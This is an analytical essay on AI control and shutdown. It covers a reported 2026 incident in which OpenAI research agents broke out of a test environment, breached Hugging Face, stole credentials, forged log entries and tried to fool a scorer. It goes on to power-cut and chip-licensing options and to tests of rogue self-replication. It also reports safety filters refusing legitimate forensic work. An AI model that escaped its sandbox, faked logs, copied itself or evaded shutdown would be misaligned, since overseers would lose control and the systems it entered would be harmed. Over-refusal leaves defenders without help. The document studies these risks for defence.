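Once Hugging Face discovered the intrusion, it closed the route the agents had used, removed their footholds and rebuilt the compromised machines. It revoked and replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It hired forensic specialists, told law enforcement and published what it knew on 16 July. It did all this without knowing who the attacker was. Its best guesses were a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed or an open-weight model without restrictions.

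Defenders can revoke a stolen credential only if they know about it, and the agents had encoded much of what they took. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face tried to decode the rest and reconstruct the attack with leading commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safety filters blocked the work because it involved submitting large amounts of real attack code, and the filters could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out.

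Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines, and finished in hours what would normally take days. Hugging Face described an asymmetry in which no usage policy restrained the attacker, while the defender's tools refused to help. It added that it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

Hugging Face's complaint concerns forensic work, and it does not blame the refusals for delaying the cut-off. The problem was not limited to one supplier's filters. Wijk and colleagues also encountered it when they used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to study the incident, until OpenAI gave them a version without the cybersecurity filters, access they called crucial. OpenAI had invited them and could vouch for them, whereas a company under attack has to prove its identity to a supplier that may never have heard of it. Hugging Face advises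 choosing and testing a capable model in advance and being able to run it in-house.

### How OpenAI found out, and what it shut down

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Meanwhile, its agents had resumed attacking OpenAI's own research systems. At 12:03 on 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity on those systems, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In those five and a half hours, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 secrets from a credential store, including some belonging to the monitoring tool. They also took over the machine running the package service and created a new administrator account.

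The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside company. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already revoked two of them during its own clean-up. During its investigation, Hugging Face had also seen the address of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, picks this exchange as the best detail of the affair. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

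The shutdown went on for ten days:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or removed |
|---|---|
| 19 July | ExploitGym runs in progress |
| 20 July | All new ExploitGym runs; six containers and 22 administrator accounts that agents had created; 311 repositories they had used for messages; at first, all outbound network access from the research environment |
| By 23 July | All work using the research model's family, whose weights OpenAI locked away |
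| 25 July | All training and use of the research model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | One more version from the same family, still running at a low level |

OpenAI also removed the package service from the research environment and began rebuilding the compromised cluster. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, on its latest models meant for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 26 August.

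The entry for 29 July shows that OpenAI found another version running six days after it reported that family of models shut down, even though it owned the machines, knew which family it was looking for and had good reason to be thorough. That version may well have been harmless. A search for copies on other people's computers would start with none of those advantages.

### How the two claims fared

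The single-success claim describes the breach well. The agents failed thousands of times with almost no consequences for themselves, and they needed only one working route into Hugging Face. But they did not keep what they gained. Hugging Face evicted them, OpenAI stopped their runs, and the model behind most of the attack was encrypted and put in restricted storage. The breach also didn't get them the score they were after, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made the check they were trying to fool.

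This case does not show that eviction usually works against AI attackers, because these agents were looking for information about a test and showed little interest in keeping access to Hugging Face for its own sake. They put some effort into staying, by building footholds that restarted themselves. But Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee whom Forlini quotes, found that they had issued every destructive cloud command as a dry run, which only simulates the action. They had administrative access for more than 30 hours before the cut-off. An attacker that wanted to wipe Hugging Face's systems could have done a great deal in that time, and evicting it afterwards would not have restored the data.

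The rival claim, that defenders need to notice an intruder only once, fits these events less well. OpenAI's staff noticed something in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and the agents still got into Hugging Face. The June alert counts most against the claim, because the responders understood quite well what the agents were doing and let them continue.

OpenAI has since tried to fix this by requiring responders to the most serious alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged staff more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI was testing the system on an incident it already understood. The pause rule probably matters more than the extra warning, because a warning did reach people on 27 June.

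The case better supports Bejtlich's observation that intrusions leave more traces as they grow. In Lohn's model attackers keep their discoveries to themselves, whereas these agents shared theirs with hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have. But the sharing also crashed the package service in July, which finally prompted a proper investigation, and it left a huge written record of the attack.

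OpenAI could have ended the attack at any point by ending the runs. The agents ran some of their commands on outside machines, but the models choosing those commands ran on OpenAI's computers. However, OpenAI did not know about the attack. Hugging Face knew from 13 July at the latest and could shut the agents out of its own network, but it had no way to stop them running. This situation lasted a week, until a routine request about some stolen credentials brought the two companies together. That request might easily have been sent later or not at all.

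### How far to trust the accounts

Most of what is known about the defence comes from the defenders. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help check its key findings. The METR and Redwood investigators, Wijk and colleagues, had six days on site and studied the agents, not the company's response. OpenAI set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July and excluded both the messages of May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Their investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.

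The investigators also could not read most of their evidence themselves. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and handed much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model. The investigators found that it made mistakes, suspected it of taking the agents' side too readily, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The main independent account of the incident therefore relies on a monitor that shares the attacker's blind spots.

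Some of the transcripts are unreliable because the agents had found a way to make the log show a different command from the one they ran. Roughly 7% of the transcripts contain such fakes. The fakes that the investigators found were all small, obvious tests, but the investigators admit that more careful ones would be harder to find.

Hugging Face inferred that the intruder wanted to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Hugging Face's timeline describes a single "agent", where the investigators counted about 700. Hugging Face may have had no way to tell from inside its own network how many agents there were.

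### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Some security specialists think the focus on AI is misplaced. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the engineer Horatau (2026) argues that OpenAI put models trained to find weaknesses into an environment full of them. The package service let the agents write to one another, gave many of them the same login and had its own connection to the internet. One badly placed component therefore broke several kinds of isolation at once, a clear case of common-cause failure. Horatau points out that web browser designers have long assumed that a sandbox will eventually fail and have built further defences behind it.

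A good deal of evidence supports this view. According to noze, the worst of the damage at Hugging Face came from ordinary mistakes, such as a shared account that someone had wrongly given administrator rights over several clusters. OpenAI's own experiments also suggest that the setting mattered. Running ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

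On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found a key that earlier agents had left in readable storage and used it to regain administrator access. Horatau blames the clean-up after the first compromise for leaving the key there. This is less convincing because, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents stole such a key on 13 July, a week after the clean-up, in a breach that nobody had yet noticed. The episode more likely shows that an undetected success by one group of agents can give the next group a head start, even if the two run on different models.

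The "ordinary failure" reply is right about why the agents got in, but I disagree with the claim in its title that this makes AI irrelevant to the incident.

The agents also found previously unknown flaws in both companies' software, and they tried far more routes than a human team could have in the same few days. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that attacks at machine speed make "ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". Nearly every organisation has such weaknesses. If they are enough to let attackers in, breaches will be common until organisations fix them, mostly with measures that security engineers have recommended for decades.

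### Other incidents and tests of 2026

Like OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's Claude models attacked real systems during tests. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which they had broken into outside organisations' systems, and it examined the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

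These models had no sandbox to escape from, so the incidents are less informative than the Hugging Face case about breaking through defences, but more informative about detection. Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, written when Anthropic had disclosed only the first three incidents, notes that Anthropic searched for them because of what had happened at Hugging Face. The models used techniques as basic as guessing weak passwords.

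The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July. Claude Mythos 5, running with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards turned off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the model attacked just as often. The defence in this case was one maintainer's judgement about whether to accept a change, rather than a technical barrier such as a firewall.

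On 1 December, the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026), which reports that both OpenAI models took over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted a way in, but the models' safeguards were off and a setup error gave them some extra starting access. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. At that price an attacker can afford to fail many times, as the single-success claim assumes.

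The simulated network also had no active defenders. In terms of the earlier calculations, the test measures how likely an attacker is to get through the layers, but not how likely anyone is to notice or how quickly they would respond. A model in such a test isn't penalized for being easy to detect. Against a watchful security team, it might have to work more slowly, give up some of its best routes or start again after being evicted, and the test score doesn't show how much this would hinder it. The test also can't show whether an attacker would keep what it had gained once people began revoking credentials and rebuilding machines.

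A poor score can also mislead. GPT-5.6 Sol never managed to take over the institute's network, but in July a GPT-5.6 Sol agent ran commands on one of Hugging Face's production machines by repeating a method that another agent had worked out.

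## Control of buildings, power and chips

OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026 by ending programs on its own computers, without a court order or help from the electricity company. If a developer can't or won't do this, people still own everything the AI runs on, so they can disconnect its network, close the building, cut the power or stop selling it chips. These measures generally get slower and less targeted the further they are from the program, and cutting the power is much less effective than most people assume.

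### The ladder of responses

In the Brown University report *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) ask whether US authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by cutting its electricity. They conclude that nobody could do so quickly within the law. Cutting power is the last rung on their six-rung ladder of responses because it is the least precise and most costly. The table follows their ladder, but the times and the last row, on chips, are additions. The times are rough estimates, counted from the moment someone decides to act.

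| Response | Who acts | Rough time | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | Continuous | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Disconnect voluntarily and revoke credentials | Developer, cloud provider | Minutes to hours | The AI holds accounts or credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Seconds for each program | Copies run on machines the developer doesn't control |
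| 4. Close the facility | Data centre operator | Minutes to hours if willing, longer with a court order | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Internet carriers and exchanges, owners of shared data centres | Hours to days | One missed connection is enough for the AI, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Hours or more, plus the life of the backup supply | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses computers abroad |
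| Withhold new chips | Chip makers, governments | Months to years | Chips already installed keep working |

A command can end a program in seconds, but OpenAI's shutdown took ten days because most of the time goes to noticing the problem, deciding to act and finding everything that has to stop. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI now wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". These would remove the human delay, but only for behaviour that OpenAI's monitors catch.

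According to Axios, Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in every trial and reliably caught only eight. Random lapses can't explain this, because a monitor with a one-in-four chance of catching any attack in each trial would have missed only about two of the 40 all ten times. The monitoring evidently had blind spots for particular kinds of attack, so running the same check again would not have helped much.

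Revoking credentials has a similar weakness. MuleSoft, owned by Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft says the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it, which may be true of the credentials the product knows about. But OpenAI's agents had created their own accounts and hidden many of the secrets they stole.

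The operator of a data centre has the most physical control, because its staff can switch off both the servers and the generators. An electricity company can only cut the outside supply. If the operator refuses to act, a court order could force it to, though who may lawfully order a shutdown is a separate question. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) stresses that an agent might copy itself elsewhere while the court deliberates.

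The six rungs are layered defences that can fail together. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why the earlier rungs might not work: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the AI has turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer, or people can't agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable AI could bring about all four by deceiving or threatening the people in charge and by falsifying what they see. False logs alone can defeat most of the rungs, since nobody tries to shut down a system that seems to be working normally.

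Cutting the power doesn't depend on the developer's computers, so an AI that has compromised them has not necessarily compromised the power company. This gives defenders an advantage, but only once somebody outside the developer learns of the compromise.

### The case for a power cut in the middle range

Colgan and colleagues make the case for cutting power when a moderately dangerous AI runs on hardware that people can identify and nobody can stop the software. With a weak system, the developer can simply end the program. They do not present a power cut as an answer to an all-powerful AI. In a civilisational emergency, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles, and an AI that could move to other computers faster than people could detect it and issue an order would probably survive anyway.

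Their example is an agent that a medium-sized firm has adapted for commercial hacking. The firm licensed the underlying model from a big developer and runs the agent on rented machines in a shared data centre. Over several weeks the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities. It creates more credentials for itself, extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and sends the firm false logs. The developer has no control over the agent, the firm sees nothing wrong, and nobody has a full list of the accounts it holds, but its hardware is in a building with an address.

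This situation is believable, and cutting the power would be useful against an AI that is good at hacking but bad at moving to other computers. But that middle range of ability may be narrower than the example suggests. An agent with an income and access to hundreds of organisations could presumably rent computers elsewhere. It would stay in one building only if it couldn't copy its own weights, couldn't find enough suitable chips, or had no aim that required surviving.

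Finding the building may also be hard. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing than training it, so the places that could host a rogue system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. An authority that knows every giant training site might still not know where the system is running.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls faster shutdown of servers and data centres perhaps "a minor palliative", because an AI's abilities could grow before anyone noticed. That is fair for an AI whose abilities jump in days, but it understates how much faster shutdown would help against the hacking agent above, which spends weeks doing damage that its victims can see.

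### What happens when the grid connection fails

Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. PJM, which runs the grid in much of the eastern United States, counts three such events in the area around northern Virginia alone.

The largest was on 22 July 2026, when a mechanical failure put a high-voltage line out of service at 7:56 am. Data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts switched to their own backup supplies. The sudden drop in demand raised the voltage on the grid, which caused data centres drawing another 1,099 megawatts to switch as well. PJM puts the overall drop at about 3,800 megawatts, nearly 4% of the electricity its customers were using at the time. The two earlier events, on 10 July 2024 and 17 February 2025, each involved about 1,500 megawatts.

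Nobody was trying to turn the data centres off in any of these cases. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, explains the mechanism in the 2024 case in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. When the voltage dips, batteries take over at once, but they are meant to last only through a short disturbance or until a diesel generator starts. Instead of batteries, some sites use a heavy spinning flywheel to supply power while a diesel engine starts.

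The failing line in 2024 caused six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. Many of the data centres had a control that counts such dips. After a set number, typically three within a minute, it switches the site to backup power until someone reconnects it to the grid by hand. About 1,260 megawatts of data centres stayed off the grid for hours.

If a utility disconnected a rogue AI's data centre, the site would automatically switch to backup power, as it does in any other power cut. The AI wouldn't have to resist or even notice, because engineers have spent decades making sure that power cuts don't interrupt the computing.

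Grid operators rely on data centres' backup generators. In early July 2026, when electricity was running short, an emergency order directed the companies that own PJM's power lines to curtail data centres with backup generation if necessary to spare homes from blackouts. S&P Global reports that PJM's warning required large customers to be ready to switch to their own generators within 15 minutes. Grid operators therefore have a fast procedure for taking data centres off the grid, but it is designed for sites that will keep computing on backup power.

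New rules may not change this. PJM says that data centres are disconnecting too readily, and on 16 July the federal energy regulator ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for them. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, expects mandatory rules soon on staying connected through brief faults. Those rules would keep data centres on the grid, but an AI shutdown needs a way to cut off a site's grid supply and its generators at the same time. A utility could include such a mechanism in a customer's contract. Hydro-Québec's tariff for cryptocurrency miners already lets the utility order them, on two hours' notice, to cut their power use to 5% of its recent peak, although the tariff's purpose is to protect the electricity supply.

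The Virginia events lasted only hours, so they don't show that backup power can last indefinitely. A typical data centre stores enough diesel for one to three days. After that it needs deliveries, which police can stop at the gate. Cutting the power will therefore probably work in the end against a site that authorities have surrounded, but the AI will have days to copy itself or do harm unless someone has also cut the network cables. A site with its own gas turbines could keep running for as long as gas arrived, so authorities would have to close the pipeline too.

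Disconnecting a data centre is less likely to destabilise the grid than it may seem. On 22 July, PJM lost 3,800 megawatts without warning and brought supply and demand back within the required range in nine minutes, when the limit was thirty. Disconnecting a single data centre with some notice should be much easier to manage.

### How long the machines would run without people

AI hardware depends on people for backup fuel and many other things. An attacker that needs its enemies to keep its hardware running has not secured lasting control, so it matters how long that hardware could last without people.

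The servers themselves need little attention. In 2018 Microsoft sealed 864 of them in a steel cylinder and sank it off Orkney. Over the next two years they failed at about an eighth the rate of similar servers on land. AI chips run hotter and fail more often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, training stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed about 59% of the stops to the chips. Many such faults don't destroy the chip, but even if each one had, Meta would have lost about 10% of its chips a year, and half would still be working after nearly seven years.

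A large training run is also more fragile than a trained AI. One fault can halt thousands of chips working on the same calculation. Each copy of the finished model needs far fewer chips, so most copies keep running when one fails.

But Microsoft's cylinder got its electricity through a cable from the shore and its cooling from the sea. An ordinary data centre would lose power or cooling long before it ran out of working chips. NERC's review describes cooling equipment as critical to a data centre's operation, and without it the chips would have to shut down within minutes. Pumps wear out, filters clog and coolant leaks. The grid also needs people in control rooms every day. After the Virginia line failed in July, PJM's operators had to cut the output of power stations and bring the voltage back to normal. An unattended grid might get through a few disturbances like that, but probably not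 weeks of them, and its power stations would also need fuel and repairs.

Without people, an AI would probably lose most of its computing power within days or weeks, even though the chips could last for years. Nobody has tested this, and a site with its own solar panels and batteries might keep running considerably longer. An AI with time to prepare would choose such a site.

To replace people, robots would have to do a wide range of work. Inside a data centre, they would need to swap failed parts, mend leaks and service the generators. This work is fairly repetitive, the building is tidy, and a capable AI could design it around the robots. Outside, they would need to keep power stations supplied and repair lines after storms, often in places not designed for robots. To keep operating after the existing chips wear out, they would also have to run mines, chemical plants and chip factories,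 and make more robots.

This dependence is one of the defenders' best protections against a sudden takeover that leaves no people to do the work, but it is much weaker against an attacker that keeps people working. In Colgan and colleagues' example, the firm keeps paying for the agent's machines because its logs look normal, and the data centre's staff have no reason to treat the firm differently from any other customer. The dependence also gives no protection against an AI that pursues a destructive aim regardless of whether it survives.

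### Concentration and new chips

In the Virginia event of July 2026, the failure of a single line affected 3,800 megawatts of data centres, all in one utility's area. With data centres this concentrated, defenders who had the operators' cooperation could reach a great deal of computing by visiting a few places. But those buildings also run services for hospitals, banks and government departments, which makes it harder to switch off a whole site to stop one customer.

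Chip production is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips. It depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of the fast memory that AI chips require. An attacker that wanted to expand would have to buy from these suppliers, steal from their customers or persuade somebody to buy on its behalf.

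Withholding chips works slowly because it doesn't affect the ones already installed. Even if chips failed as often as in Meta's training run, an attacker cut off from all new supplies would keep most of its computing power for years. It would fall behind defenders who could still buy new chips, but this would matter much more in a long contest than in one lasting a few weeks, where it would make little difference.

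Governments could shut down AI chips much faster if the chips needed permission to run. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposed AI chips that work only with a valid licence, according to Axios. A government could then stop a chip by refusing to renew its licence, without having to find the building that houses it. Versions of the technology exist. The think tank says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate so that all the most advanced ones had the mechanism. Chips sold before then would be unaffected.

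Licensing would also create a new common-cause failure, because an attacker that stole the ability to issue licences could keep its own chips running and switch off the defenders'. A developer that relies on AI to monitor other AI would then lose its monitors too. Separate licensing authorities in several countries would reduce this danger but give an attacker more places to steal a licence from.

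### Last resorts against an AI that has spread

Closing one building won't stop an AI that is already running in many countries. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research organisation RAND, considers three drastic options that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice. All three are meant for an AI so dangerous that governments would accept enormous damage to stop it.

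The most destructive option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon exploding in space would produce a burst of energy that induces high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The pulse would reach about 50,000 volts per metre at full strength, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But a windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse tenfold, and Vermeer suspects that large data centres are especially well shielded.

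Each explosion could affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would exceed three-quarters of its full strength over only about a tenth of that area. Covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out so that the atmosphere could recover after each one, and the interval needed is unknown.

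The pulses would cause immense harm. They could wreck power grids and communications that people need to survive and to fight the AI, and they would look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would hold, and prefers cutting the power wherever the targets are known. If the pulse also brought down power lines but left shielded chips intact, some data centres would run for days on backup generators while the homes around them had no electricity.

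A global internet shutdown would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer looks at three ways to attempt one:

- The biggest network companies could all withdraw the routing information that tells other networks how to reach them. This would make nearly the whole internet unreachable, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a clever AI might set up other routes.
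- Governments could shut down the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, and nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, when stored copies expired. An AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
- People could physically disconnect the exchanges where networks meet and the undersea cables between continents. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and over 600 active or planned cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would remain.

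Vermeer considers the domain name system the easiest of these to attack, but it exists because people can't remember strings of numbers, so losing it could hurt the defenders more than the AI. Any successful internet shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services and the control of power and water systems. It would only contain the AI, and people would still have to hunt down every copy without the internet to organise the search.

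The remaining option is to send specialised AI against the rogue one. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the machines that the rogue AI uses and waste their computing power. "Hunter/killer" AI would break into those machines and delete it. Both would need to be very good at hacking, and both might escape human control. Vermeer doubts that a hunter AI could be free enough to beat an unrestrained opponent while staying obedient to people. The rogue AI might also find and use the vermin's off switch.

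These tools would do less direct damage than the other options, and Vermeer rates them as relatively more likely to work, though still highly speculative. Their main advantage comes from the defenders' physical control of data centres. A rogue AI might have to scavenge computing power from scattered machines, while the defenders could give a hunter AI whole data centres. If ability depends on computing power, the extra computing power could make up for the restrictions that keep the hunter under control. The advantage disappears if the rogue AI also has a large data centre. Cutting off that data centre's power would then help the hunter, even if copies of the rogue AI survived elsewhere.

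Vermeer concludes that none of the options is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that prevention matters most. But Vermeer assumes an AI that can already function without human maintainers, which no existing AI can do, and leaves out local measures such as cutting power to individual data centres. If an AI still needed technicians and fuel deliveries, governments that had agreed on a plan in advance could close sites one by one while people kept the rest of the grid and the internet running.

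## Copies that run beyond the developer's reach

A rogue copy is a model running on hardware that its developer does not control, with no person in charge of it. The developer can't shut it down, and police can't go to the site if nobody knows where it is. Copying could therefore cancel most of the advantage people get from physical control, but only if copies spread faster than people can find them and close the sites one by one.

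### The hardware one copy needs

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, gives an idea of how small the hosting sites that Colgan and colleagues describe could be. The chips running it need enough memory to hold its weights, which take up about 1.56 terabytes, with some room to spare. The chip maker AMD ran it on a single machine with eight of its MI355X chips. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran it on 32 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, spread over four machines, at $64 an hour. The model was ready to answer questions eleven minutes after the software started. Meta's training run for Llama 3, an older model, used about 500 times as many chips as Hyperstack did.

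These are close to minimum set-ups. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for commercial use, according to the hosting company Northflank, but a rogue copy can operate with slower responses. Rent is about $46,000 a month, which is a lot for a lone criminal but very little for a medium-sized company.

A copy of an open-weight model would be months behind the best closed models. The research group Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months. A joint British and American assessment listed by AISI, the UK AI Security Institute, also found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading US closed models in hacking. Less capable models need much less hardware. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a gaming chip costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that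 the real lag may be longer because developers tend to tune small models for benchmarks.

Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, argues that today's large models are so big that their covert spread would be easy to detect, at least until hardware and algorithms improve. This is convincing for stolen machines, whose owner would notice 32 expensive chips suddenly running at full capacity. It is less convincing for rented machines, because many customers pay to run popular open-weight models, and from outside a rogue copy with a paid-up account would look much like any other customer.

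### METR's rogue replication threat model

In 2024 METR described AI agents that spread in this way as a threat in their own right, which it called "rogue replication". METR later defined it as the ability of AI systems to acquire and maintain the resources they need to operate independently of humans, and to evade shutdown. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which draws on METR's work, breaks this down into making money, getting computing power, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to security measures.

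The agent first needs the weights. A closed model would have to get its own weights out of its developer's network. For a model the size of Kimi K3, that takes about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, a common speed for an office connection. If the developer limited outgoing traffic from the machines holding the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take about two weeks, giving the security team much longer to notice. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights because anyone can download them.

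A copy's ability to earn money is harder to judge. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent that would keep its income in a cryptocurrency wallet, pay its own bills and buy computing for another copy once it had saved enough. It cites a real agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That would pay for roughly three hours of Hyperstack's Kimi K3 set-up, or might just cover a week's rent on one A100, an older Nvidia chip that can run a small model. So honest work on this scale could perhaps keep a weak copy running, but it couldn't pay for a strong one.

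Fraud might bring in more money. Defenders would struggle to stop every scam, but they have a better chance of preventing the proceeds from being spent on large amounts of computing, because fewer companies sell it and those companies can check who their customers are. *Self-Sovereign Agent* acknowledges that its agents would depend on suppliers willing to take cryptocurrency or other digital payments. An agent that only buys answers from a company running the model isn't yet a rogue copy, because the company can cut it off at any time.

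In November 2025, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that if progress stayed on trend, agents developed over the following six months were unlikely to manage all this while people tried to stop them. Its main reason was that an agent hiding from police and fraud investigators has to be reliable, and agents that did well on hour-long coding tasks were still making catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. The reasoning holds up well, but the forecast does not cover the models that have come out since spring 2026.

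### What the tests have measured

AISI built RepliBench, published in 2025, to measure separately the skills a model needs to copy itself. Its 20 groups of tasks cover obtaining model weights, obtaining money and computing power, installing a copy on new machines, and keeping it there. In one group, an agent has to pass a financial service's identity checks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the 20. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were best at getting money and computing power. They were worse at installing copies and at keeping access to the machines afterwards, which matters most for surviving removal.

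A real attempt would be harder than these scores suggest. AISI notes that the tasks are simplified and that an AI would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages gets through all four only 13% of the time. The tests also allow repeated attempts, which a real target such as a bank's fraud team might not. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a more than 50% chance of success on 15 of the 20 task groups when given ten attempts at each task. If attempts are independent, a 7% chance per attempt is enough to reach that level.

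Air and colleagues at Palisade Research then tested hacking and copying together. Their agent had to find a flaw in a website, use it to get login details for the server, copy a model and its software to the server, and get the new copy to answer questions. The closed models have no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead.

| Model | Model it installed | Runs that produced a working copy |
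|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% |

The percentages exclude runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of its runs and GPT-5.4 refused 56%. Refusals offer little protection with an open-weight model, because anyone who has the weights can train the model not to refuse.

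The copies could also copy themselves. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, breaking into each new server through a different kind of flaw. No one intervened after the first instruction. The researchers stopped the run when the last copy was ready to continue.

This shows that copying itself is no longer much of an obstacle, but not that a model could do the same on the open internet. Each server had one easily exploited flaw, no security software, login details where the agent could find them, and a suitable chip. The agent also knew the address of its next target in advance. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck is probably finding vulnerable machines with the right chips, which they did not test.

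They also point out that a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intruder, according to 2024 figures from the security company Mandiant. This comparison makes the spread look harder to stop than it is. A population that kept doubling every hour would pass a million in under a day, but the copies would very likely run out of badly defended machines with the right chips long before that. The speed of the spread depends on how quickly the copies find new machines, and copying time hardly matters.

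Hardly anyone has tested whether an AI can survive attempts to remove it. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes a simulation in which an automated process periodically shuts down some of the services an agent is running, to free up resources. That is a start, but the process doesn't search for the agent the way a security team would.

All these tests measure whether models are able to replicate themselves. At the end of 2025, AISI had seen no model try to do so spontaneously. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many downloadable models, but even they ran on OpenAI's computers throughout.

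While replication scores rose, companies gave replication a smaller role in their safety policies. Air and colleagues trace how Anthropic first treated it as a trigger for stronger safeguards, downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer holds up releases. METR's focus has shifted too, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* concentrates on what AI agents do inside the companies that develop them. There is a decent argument for that focus, since an agent inside a developer already has the computing power that a rogue copy would have to find. But even if the danger inside developers is bigger, the 2026 results give no reason to think that the danger from rogue copies has gone away.

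### Spreading against removal

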